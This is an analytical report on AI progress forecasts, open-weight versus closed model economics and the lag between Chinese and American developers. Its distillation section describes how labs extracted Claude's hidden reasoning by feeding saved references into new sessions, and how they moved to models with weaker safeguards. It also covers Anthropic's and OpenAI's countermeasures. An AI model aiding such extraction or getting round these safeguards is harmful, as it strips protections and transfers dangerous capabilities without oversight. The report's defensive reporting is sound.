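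METR's assessment was their biggest reason. If 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up comes from AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the formula above, with a at 0.5 and no extra computing for experiments, that takes 1.7², or about 2.9, times as much labour, so making each employee 1.7 times as productive would fall far short.

Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their main model gives a median of February 2027, but only after they discard every simulated history that doesn't match the 1.7-fold figure. Before METR's report, even their most aggressive forecaster's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The February date therefore rests on a small share of the simulations from a model that had just failed a test, and they haven't worked out why. The simpler methods don't have this problem, but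 several of them also depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In response to this update, thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at slightly under 50%, which seems easier to defend.

### How far the trend can be extended

A plateau in the next few months is unlikely, partly because developers have already trained better models than they have released. METR saw results from three internal Anthropic models, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as better than anything the public had seen. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, and may have released some of that progress since. OpenAI's perplexity figures show a further gain from GPT-6.2 to its next internal model.

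Beyond that, the case depends on trends continuing. If the time horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, in late 2027, and about 4,000 hours, or two working years, a year later. The 2027 forecast requires one more year of progress at last year's pace, and no known bottleneck rules that out. The 2028 forecast also requires developers to make up for slower growth in chips, either with better algorithms or with automated research that meets the condition above, though nobody has shown that automated research meets it.

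Companies could also slow down on purpose. In September, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Several of Anthropic's main rivals supported the call. METR found that Anthropic was working at about double its earlier pace in the weeks before and after the appeal.

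## Whether buyers keep paying for the best model

Continued progress at the frontier helps closed developers only if customers will pay for it. Early in 2026, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that some will and others won't, so commoditisation and rapid growth happen at once. In his account, closed developers sell the best agents at high margins, while open-weight models become a commodity for cheap, repetitive or customised work.

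### Lambert's two markets

Lambert thinks people who used the coding agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 for complex work obviously got more done, and that anyone who relies on such an agent will always pay for the best one. He says he would pay $2,000 a month for his own tools.

Besides a model, a coding agent needs servers and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and keeps track of its work. A closed developer can design all of these to fit together, while an open-weight developer has to make a model that works reasonably well with many companies' software and hardware. If extra intelligence stops being useful, Lambert expects closed developers to compete on speed and efficiency instead. He predicts that a few of them will share the top of the market, as in cloud computing, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will each be worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion in five to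 ten years.

Different companies host an open-weight model, help customers fine-tune it and supply the software around it. Each has competitors, so prices fall towards cost. A business finds a model that does one task well enough, adapts it and then leaves it in place, because setting it up took a lot of work. Lambert expects this market to be worth far more than OpenAI and Anthropic put together, with the money spread over many companies.

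The weakest step in Lambert's argument is the claim that people who rely on agents will always pay for the best. It fits heavy users like Lambert, who choose their own tools, but a company that pays for thousands of agents might accept a slightly worse one at a third of the price. Open-weight models can also now do many of the coding jobs that were Lambert's main example of premium work, so the boundary between the two markets is moving. Lambert gives no figures for his claim that the open-weight market will be larger.

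Data from 2026 can test only part of Lambert's argument, which is about the next five to ten years. He warns that scarce chips and investors' subsidies are distorting prices in the meantime.

### Shares of tokens and shares of spending

Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, according to a Mozilla count reported by Tom's Hardware. Closed providers took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter, but that figure is from May to September 2025. Closed models also processed close to 80% of the tokens in those months, according to research by Nagle and Yue described by MIT Sloan. Mozilla compares figures from different dates when it sets open models' one-third share of usage beside their 4% share of revenue.

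Within the 2025 data, price explains the difference. If open-weight models process a share x of the tokens and closed models cost k times as much per token, open-weight models' share of spending is

x / (x + k(1 − x)).

In the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle reports that closed models cost about six times as much per token as open-weight models on average. At that ratio, open-weight models with 20% of tokens would earn 4% of revenue, which matches the revenue data. They would need 86% of tokens to earn half the revenue.

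Newer figures come from Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In the table, the June figures are from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), July's from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), August's from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and September's from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

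| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Closed price per token, as a multiple of open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | about 6 |
| August | 56% | 14% | about 8 |
| September | over 71% | about 23% | about 8 |

Closed models still received most of the spending in September, which is consistent with Lambert's account. But open-weight models' share of spending had risen almost sixfold in three months, and not all of the added spending was on cheap, repetitive work. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 accounted for the entire July increase. They cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and Vercel describes them as the first open-weight models to do a meaningful share of the work that used to go to closed models.

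Closed models' share of spending on the gateway fell in July, but spending on them still rose by about 30% because total spending grew 37%. Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the money spent on coding agents that month, although DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens.

Anthropic's share of all gateway spending then fell from 64% in August to about 32% in Vercel's November index, which put OpenAI at nearly 15%, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. Image, video and decision-making models were growing on the platform at the time, so some of the fall may reflect a wider mix of products rather than customers leaving.

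Neither OpenRouter nor Vercel represents the whole market. OpenRouter handles roughly 1% of world spending on running models, and both platforms attract developers who like to switch between models. Vercel values every request at list price, so its figures exclude private discounts. Its spending shares also count only four open-weight developers, which understates the open-weight total.

Token counts can also mislead, because one agent task can use as many tokens as many chatbot questions combined. Business Standard reports that in June the five models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were all open-weight, while closed American providers still led by number of requests.

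### What a failed task costs

Claude Fable cost $1.80 more per task than Kimi K3, according to the Economist's July figures, reprinted in Hindustan Times. Whether Claude Fable is worth the extra money depends on what happens when a task fails.

Say a failure costs a buyer h dollars, and Fable fails less often than K3 by Δp. Fable is the cheaper choice overall if

Δp × h > $1.80.

For a software company, a failure might waste an hour of an engineer's time, worth $100. Fable then pays for itself if it prevents two failures in every hundred tasks. If a mistake in sorting an email costs $1, even a perfect model wouldn't justify the higher price. This is a good reason to expect two markets, one for the best models and one for cheaper ones, even if no buyer wants the best for its own sake.

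The same calculation shows how a buyer can move from one market to the other. In the earlier ten-step example, the frontier model's success rate was five percentage points higher, which saves $5 a task if each failure costs $100. If both models' error rates fall tenfold, the lead shrinks to half a point, worth 50 cents a task. The buyer should then switch to K3, even though neither prices nor the time lag between the models has changed. But a buyer who moves on to hundred-step tasks faces a five-point difference again, and each failure probably costs more.

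Eric Glyman, co-chief executive of the corporate card company Ramp, thinks many buyers should already be switching to cheaper models. He suggested that if accounting needs an IQ of 120, raising it to 150 adds little, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026). For a coding agent that runs in the background, Ramp will accept 10% more time in exchange for halving the price. Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* quotes Coinbase as keeping some AI costs roughly flat while its use grew exponentially, by sending suitable requests to cheaper models.

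### Falling prices and flat spending

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

At Epoch AI's figure of 13-fold a year, the price of a given capability falls to about a third in five months, roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up. The figure holds capability constant, so it covers only what models could already do. It doesn't prove that models are losing their value, though people who expect commoditisation read it that way. If capability keeps growing, buyers can spend their savings on newer models. On Vercel, the price per token of closed frontier models rose about 12% in June, as cheap open-weight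 models were gaining users. The average price fell 13.6% in July entirely because customers used more cheap models.

The change in total spending when prices fall is a more useful measure, and it depends on the elasticity of demand, ε. If the price changes by a factor p, use changes by a factor of p^(−ε) and spending by p^(1 − ε). A price cut therefore raises spending when ε is above 1 and lowers it when ε is below 1.

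聯合新聞網's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026) reports OpenRouter's estimates of the price elasticity of demand, which fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter of 2026 and to 1.2 so far in the fourth. Halving the price would raise spending by about 15% at an elasticity of 1.2, but more than twentyfold at 5.5, which is hard to believe as an effect of price alone. Use was also growing because models improved and more people started using agents. The falling estimate is still bad news for closed developers, but it probably reflects both a weaker response to price and slower growth from other causes.

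A summer sale gives cleaner evidence. OpenAI discounted two of its cheaper models, Terra and Luna, for less than three weeks, while its flagship, Sol, stayed at list price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* found that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, against 1.1-fold for Sol. Terra and Luna took most of their added market share from other developers. So a developer can win a lot of business by cutting prices when its rivals don't, but much of that gain would disappear if they cut prices too.

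Rivals did cut their prices in the autumn. Spending on tokens by Ramp's customers rose 42% in July but only 1.5% across August and September combined. In October, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), it rose 1.65% while the average price fell 21%, which implies that use grew by almost 30% that month. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that spending in the week to 15 November was 12% higher than a month earlier, so the slowdown in spending may already be ending.

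Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, mainly blames price cuts at the frontier and more efficient models. However, Tunguz (2026) points out in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that Ramp's corporate card data leaves out direct contracts and cloud marketplaces, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

In Ramp's data, one per cent of companies account for 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). Those companies spent a record $10,199 per employee in October. UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September* reports that the median company spends $12 to $15 per employee a month, and that Kharazian doubts car dealerships or medical offices will ever need what the top 1% buy.

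So Lambert's premium market exists but is narrow. Kharazian says almost all the spending comes from fast-growing, venture-funded technology companies, so the market depends partly on investors' willingness to keep funding them. Spending may broaden. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts businesses' spending on AI at $177 billion for the year, more than four times the 2025 total, though Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

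### Reasons to choose a model besides capability

Nagle and Yue argue that buyers overpay for closed models. They found open models that matched closed ones at much lower prices, and estimated that switching could save businesses about $25 billion a year. They suggest that closed models may dominate for reasons other than quality. But some of what looks like habit or brand loyalty may be a preference for more capable models, since open-weight models do worse on tests their developers couldn't practise for.

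**Switching costs** are low for the model itself. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that a model's use on Vercel's gateway halves about every six weeks. Six in ten of the teams that moved went to a different developer. Lambert predicted the opposite, that businesses would set up a model and leave it alone, but he had customised models in mind, and Vercel's gateway is designed to make switching easy.

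**Reliability** includes whether a model will still be available next month. In June, a US export-control order took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. The Economist reported that many customers tried open-weight models as a result. Fable's traffic quickly recovered when it came back, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. A company that has downloaded a model doesn't face this risk, and one that rents an open-weight model can usually find another host.

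Some companies also choose open weights for privacy, because they can keep their data on their own machines. In Mozilla's survey of more than 1,410 developers, 28% of those who chose open models gave privacy as the main reason, almost as many as the 30% who gave cost.

Support gives closed models an advantage at large companies. Among companies with more than 1,000 employees that had adopted each kind of model, Mozilla found that 73% got closed models into production and 57% got open ones into production. These figures are sometimes mistaken for adoption rates. At companies with 50 employees or fewer, the rates were almost equal, at 54% for closed models and 53% for open ones. Large companies can buy help with closed models, and projects with an established vendor reached production 67% of the time, compared with 33% for those that companies built alone. Hosting companies could sell the same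 help for open-weight models, so this advantage may not last.

Demand for hosted open models is growing slowly. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, 6.1% of the businesses buying AI through Ramp paid a company that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January.

The **harness** may be closed developers' most durable advantage. Mozilla describes an independent harness that beat an AI developer's own by almost 22 percentage points on a coding benchmark. Within two months the developer had adapted its harness to its newest model and overtaken the best outside one. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work even though K3 scores higher on their own set of benchmarks, partly because they think Anthropic has built better products around its model. An open-weight developer could build a harness too, but it would then be competing as Lambert describes, by selling a complete product.

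### What the finances show

According to Tunguz, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 13.6 times as much as a year earlier. About 80% was for metered use, so customers can reduce their bills as soon as they find something cheaper. Anthropic's quarterly growth jumped from 48% to 132% after Opus 4.5 lowered the cost per task, and Tunguz sees this as evidence that demand is highly elastic. But Opus 4.5 was also a much better model, and the sales figures don't show how much of the jump came from lower cost and how much from higher quality.

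Few developers' margins are public. Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter and probably fell in the third. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion, growing fourfold a year. Rents for AI chips have risen 48% in a year, according to Tunguz, while token prices have fallen. Closed developers can protect their margins only if each chip produces more tokens. So far, efficiency has improved quickly enough to offset much of the pressure from higher rents and lower prices.

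OpenAI is in a worse position. Its operating loss was about $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, more than 20 times Anthropic's. It expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and has told investors to expect $105 billion in 2027. OpenAI says its annualised revenue grew more than 70% in the third quarter, but in December Fortune reported that its growth rate was stagnating. The share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI was 40.6% in October, the same as a year before, while Anthropic's share rose from 16.6% to 44.8%. OpenAI therefore seems to be losing more to Anthropic, a closed rival, than to open-weight models.

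Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 19 November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, or roughly 19 times its annualised revenue in October. Investors who expected strict commoditisation, with prices close to running cost, would be unlikely to pay that much. The share price doesn't show whether Anthropic's investors are right, or whether they are betting on a lead in capability, the company's products or a market with few sellers.

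Anthropic's market value is also a noisy measure. Freedom Bunker put it at about $1.4 trillion on 1 December, below the value implied by the offering price. By 4 December, Fortune reported that the shares were about 45% above the offering price. The lag between open-weight and frontier models did not change that much in three days. The offering covered only about 5% of the company, and the value of a fast-growing company is very sensitive to small changes in expectations. In the simplest valuation formula, a company is worth next year's profit divided by (r − g), where r is the return investors require and g is long-run growth. If r is 10%, raising g from 5% to 7% increases the company's value by two-thirds.

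### Signs that commoditisation is arriving

Tunguz plans to watch spending against use, chip rents against token prices, and gross margins against a level of 40%. Together with the market data, that gives several figures to follow in 2027:

| Figure | Latest value | What commoditisation would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models' share of spending on Vercel | about 77% (September) | A continued fall, with total spending on closed models falling too |
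| Elasticity of demand on OpenRouter | 1.2 (fourth quarter so far) | Below 1 for several quarters |
| Anthropic's gross margin | about 44% (second quarter) | Below 40% even after chip rents stop rising |
| Share of Anthropic's revenue from models under six months old | over 80% | A large fall, as customers stay on older models |

A price war among closed developers could change the first three figures even without competition from open-weight models. The launch of a better, more expensive closed model is a more direct test, because buyers have to decide whether the improvement is worth the higher price.

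GPT-6 Astra launched on Vercel in September 2026 at twice the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol, and within two days it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5, launched earlier that year, fell from 13.2% of all model spending there in July to 4.9% in August, when nine in ten of the teams using it cut back. More of them moved to Opus 5, which costs about half as much, than to any other model. Some buyers will pay double for a model they think is better, but they can drop it within weeks. In both cases most of the money seems to have stayed with closed developers. If open-weight models were taking over the premium market, teams leaving Fable would have gone to Kimi or GLM instead.

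## What keeps open-weight developers close and what could change the lag

The lag affects how long a closed developer can charge extra for a new model, and it has stayed at about five months on average. That is surprisingly short given that the Chinese companies trailing the frontier have far less money and far fewer chips than their American rivals.

In the formula from the case for rapid growth, the lag is log(k) / log(a) years, where k is the leader's advantage in computing and a is the yearly gain in efficiency. With a at 4, which was Amodei's guess, and k at 10, that comes to 20 months. It can be as short as five only if reproducing a result takes less computing than discovering it did. Call that saving f:

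L = log(k / f) / log(a)

If k is 10, f has to be about 5.6, so the follower needs less than a fifth of the computing. Outsiders don't know the true values of k and f, but Nathan Lambert describes a saving of this kind in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He says American developers put a lot of effort into big new steps, while Chinese developers concentrate on catching up, which takes fewer resources.

### Research, staff, data and chips

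Part of the saving comes from published research. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, a design that uses fewer computing resources to process long texts. Moonshot's K3 uses a similar design and Alibaba's latest Qwen models use a related one, so the idea went from paper to frontier-scale models in under two years. Lambert thinks Chinese developers gain a lot from deliberately building on one another's work. In Silicon Valley, he says, researchers tend to spread technical secrets by chatting with friends at other companies.

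Hiring probably helps followers less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. It also notes that the companies with the most computing power made many of the biggest discoveries, including scaling laws and reasoning models. Followers can copy these discoveries, but they are unlikely to make new ones faster than the leaders do.

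Training data gets cheaper with time. Much of today's training uses reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. A few American developers pay enormous sums for new ones, and Lambert reports that trailing developers buy them later at a steep discount. This helps most in coding, which has plenty of public material, and may help less in professional fields where more of the data is private.

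Followers also make their own discoveries. Moonshot says K3 turns computing into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier. If the leaders improve fourfold a year, even that large a gain isn't enough to keep up without help from the other channels.

Chips are the scarcest input. A week before K3 came out, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" (The Decoder, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). Lambert attributes K3 to Chinese developers having had fewer customers to serve, which let them use more of their chips for training. That advantage shrinks as these developers gain customers.

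### What distillation transfers

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many requests, saves the responses and trains its own model to predict them. The most valuable responses include the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI and Anthropic hide this reasoning, so distillers try to recover it. Anthropic's interface returns a coded reference to Claude's reasoning instead of the text. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning.

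Anthropic's experiments suggest that the gains are broad. Reasoning copied from a frontier model made a student model better at coding and at working as an agent, even though it came from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had collected. It could also improve the student's dangerous skills in biology or hacking, even when the copied material contained little about either, and the student does not inherit the original model's safeguards.

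Copying a teacher's saved responses does less to teach a model to recover from its own mistakes, because they show what the teacher did in its own situation. Reinforcement learning helps teach this because the model learns from its own attempts. This is why Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to. Beren (2026) similarly argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that frontier outputs are an excellent way to start a model reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

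On the other side, the think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers gain more, and faster, by using American models' responses at each stage of training. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, calls the size of the transfer unclear, and the public evidence supports him. Anthropic has published how many exchanges it attributes to each company, but that doesn't show how much better they made anyone's model:

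| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

A comparison of Alibaba and Moonshot suggests that distillation isn't the main cause of Chinese developers' progress. Alibaba collected more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but in July Lambert ranked Moonshot's K3 third among developers' best models and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max eighth. The comparison isn't conclusive, because some of Alibaba's data may have gone into later models.

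The table also includes uses that aren't really copying. Alibaba used Claude to build practice environments and to help with research on model design, and Z.ai used it to grade outputs and filter training data. The companies would lose this help with their research too if Anthropic managed to shut them out.

In June, Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that independent developers distil because they lack good data, while the big technology companies can get data from their other businesses. But the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured came from Alibaba, which counts against the claim about big companies.

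### The dispute over Kimi K3

Anthropic had been making these accusations for months before K3 appeared. In February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warned federal agencies of "industrial-scale" campaigns, mostly from China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

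Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, and rumours that it was a copy of Claude spread at once. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied them on 21 July. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that he credited K3's performance to original work on its architecture and described three techniques, including a training method that he said gets the results of 40 trillion tokens of data from 20 trillion.

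The next day Kratsios made the accusation official. According to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026), he wrote that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips, probably in Thailand. Moonshot didn't respond to Nextgov's request for comment, so its public denial came before this specific charge.

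Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on television the day before Kratsios's post (Quartz, 2026). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he then also put the Entity List "on the table". Being listed would prevent a company from getting American technology without a licence. The administration said it still supported open-weight models and ordinary distillation, and objected only to large-scale covert copying.

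Kratsios published no evidence, and the timing makes his claim hard to assess. Anthropic had released Fable only about five weeks before K3, and an export-control order had kept it offline for almost three of those weeks. That left Moonshot little more than two weeks to collect Fable's responses and train on them. China's Ministry of Commerce also cited the short interval between Chinese and American releases in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), and added that American companies distil Chinese models. According to Anthropic's September account, Moonshot's requests went mostly to Opus, an older family of models. The public evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it distilled Fable in particular.

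Two other observations suggest copying but don't show how much it mattered. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That suggests the training data included Claude's outputs, but a small amount might be enough to cause this. K3 also did poorly at hacking and mathematics for a model that scored so high elsewhere. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests this could be a sign of distillation. But Anthropic found that copied reasoning helps across subjects, so uneven skills are a poor test for distillation.

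Distillation seems to have played a limited role, judging by the quantities. If an exchange averages 5,000 tokens, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges amount to 115 billion tokens, or about 0.6% of the 20 trillion in Huang Zhenxin's example. The role could still have been larger, because a small amount of good data late in training can have a large effect. Lambert, who strongly supports open models, concluded that distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who attacked K3's release for reducing the returns on frontier models, also accepted that distillation couldn't explain K3's performance.

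American companies quickly objected to the threatened restrictions. In late July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter opposing limits on open models, which Microsoft, IBM, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. Google and OpenAI, which like Anthropic had not signed at first, added their names the next day. By the weekend the letter had 235 signatories, @IT reports. Many of these companies sell chips, computers or hosting, and cheap models increase demand for all three.

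Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new measures cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99%. The company restricted how reasoning can move between accounts, trained two classifiers to catch attempts to extract it, and began linking fraudulent accounts so it could ban whole networks. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests, which makes trial and error expensive. Anthropic has also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

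Anthropic can measure only what people extract from its own platform. When Fable's safeguards hindered them, Z.ai's staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because they judged the protections weaker. This workaround is becoming less effective. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the success rate of attempts to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, a distiller would need about 270 times as many attempts to collect the same amount. The distiller could still train on final answers, which a company can't hide from someone who appears to be a customer.

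### What could lengthen the lag

The November forecast of a lag of up to nine months rests partly on tighter chip controls. According to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* in Tom's Hardware, Chinese developers had been renting restricted Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals. Data centres in the region now have spare capacity, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it can't get enough computing power.

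Chinese chips can't easily replace Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, and its memory is about a fifth as fast. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips anyway. A developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it can get and power enough.

The formula shows how large a change would produce a nine-month lag. The first row is the illustrative case from above, with a at 4 throughout:

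| Case | Leader's computing advantage (k) | Follower's saving (f) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5.6 | 5 months |
| Tighter chip controls | 16 | 5.6 | 9 months |
| Less to copy | 10 | 3.5 | 9 months |
| Both | 16 | 3.5 | 13 months |

A nine-month lag is therefore a plausible forecast. It would require the leaders' computing advantage to grow by 60%, or open-weight developers to lose a bit more than a third of what they save by following.

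Closed developers can also withhold their best models from the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models. Withholding a model delays when followers can start learning from it, so they fall further behind the company's internal frontier even if their lag behind the public frontier stays the same.

Automated research could widen the lag more than any of these if followers have too few chips to run as many AI researchers and experiments as the leader did at the same level. If a follower needs 1.25 months to match each month of the leader's progress, it takes 15 months to match a year of progress, and a five-month lag grows to eight months. If it needs two months, the lag grows by a year.

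So far, followers have softened this by renting the leaders' models. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If closed developers keep their best automated researchers for internal use, followers will have to rely on older ones. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace makes a growing lag a serious possibility, though it isn't yet visible in general benchmarks.

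### What could shorten it

A plateau at the frontier would let followers catch up within months. Faster progress in algorithms would also shorten the lag, but it would help followers less. If efficiency improved eightfold a year, twice Amodei's figure, the five-month lag would fall to 3.3 months. But k / f would stay the same, so the leader would still have 1.8 times as much effective computing as the follower.

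Followers narrow the gap only through methods the leaders don't also use, and open developers tend to publish theirs. Moonshot makes its core techniques and papers public, according to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*, so OpenAI and Anthropic can read about them too. Knowledge flows much less freely from the leaders to open developers. Lambert thinks open models could win outright only if training costs fell something like a hundredfold, or if many groups could train expert models separately and merge them.

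An American company with plenty of chips could shorten the lag immediately by releasing the weights of its best model, but none of the leaders has done so. The newer American open-weight models have done well at small sizes. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B both score 20 on the Intelligence Index. K3.1 Pro scores more than twice that, so these American releases don't bring open weights closer to the frontier, though they do reduce buyers' dependence on China.

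### Why companies give weights away

Large companies mostly publish weights to sell something else. According to @IT's summary of RedMonk's analysis, Nvidia's Nemotron models help sell chips and IBM's Granite models help sell consulting and software. Alibaba and Google use their models to bring customers to their clouds, and advertising can cover development costs at Google and Meta. These businesses could fund open-weight models for years, but they don't need the free model to be the best one. Google keeps Gemini closed and gives away the smaller Gemma. Meta moved from the open-weight Llama to the closed Muse Spark.

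Publishing weights helps start-ups get the attention they need. Lambert thinks Chinese developers first did it because they wanted users and feedback, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that it also lets a company short of chips reach more users than it could serve itself. Moonshot still earns most of its revenue from selling access to its models. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, has said that open-weight models are expensive to develop and that there is often no clear way to earn the money back.

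China's government has reasons to help open-weight developers. In July, Xi Jinping publicly committed the country's AI industry to open source. Lambert interprets this as a plan to spread the technology first and profit later, as China did with cars and solar panels. State support includes a fund of about $8 billion, which has backed Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The fund would pay for fewer than two of the $5 billion models in the commodity case, or about nine if followers need less than a fifth of that amount per model.

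Z.ai's accounts show how much staying close to the frontier also depends on investors. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the company's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January at a valuation of $7 billion. By mid-July it was worth about $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. Anthropic is valued at 19 times its revenue. At that multiple, Z.ai would need $3.4 billion in revenue to justify its valuation, which it would reach in 2030 if revenue kept doubling every year.

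A high share price lets a developer raise more money by selling new shares. For a company valued at $65 billion, selling new shares worth 5% of its value would raise over $3 billion, about 30 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue. Z.ai also plans a second listing in Shanghai. But this funding can disappear quickly if the share price falls, as Z.ai's did after K3's release.

Developers have begun to hold more back. Willison notes that Moonshot's K2 licence asked only the largest commercial users to display the model's name, while its K3 licence requires hosts to enter a separate agreement, a much heavier condition. Alibaba put commercial restrictions on its largest Qwen 3.8 model and kept the larger Qwen 4 closed. Developers are also waiting longer to publish a model's weights after announcing it, and RedMonk finds that the reasons are increasingly commercial rather than about safety. Chinese developers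 typically wait 10 to 14 days, while American ones often wait more than 100. If Chinese developers waited as long as American ones, the lag for people who download models would grow by about three months, even if the models were just as good.

### Why the lag has been so steady

The lag need not stay at five months, but its steadiness may be more than a coincidence. A follower that falls further behind speeds up because it has more to copy: more published papers, more discounted training environments and more powerful models to learn from. As it gets closer to the frontier, it has less to copy and slows down.

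Suppose a follower covers 0.5 + 0.1 × L months of the leader's progress each month, where L is its current lag in months. At a lag of five months, it moves as fast as the leader. At eight months it covers 1.3 months of progress, so the lag shrinks, and at two months it covers 0.7, so the lag grows. These numbers are made up, but any rule of this form pulls the lag back towards one value after each major release.

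Distillation, cheaper data and the knowledge that an approach works all depend on another developer being ahead. A follower that caught up would lose most of these savings and would then need as much effective computing as the leader to pass it. This is a good reason to doubt Mozilla's trend lines, which show open-weight models overtaking closed ones in the second half of 2027. Other channels, such as a follower's own algorithms and chips, would still help close the gap if the frontier stopped advancing.

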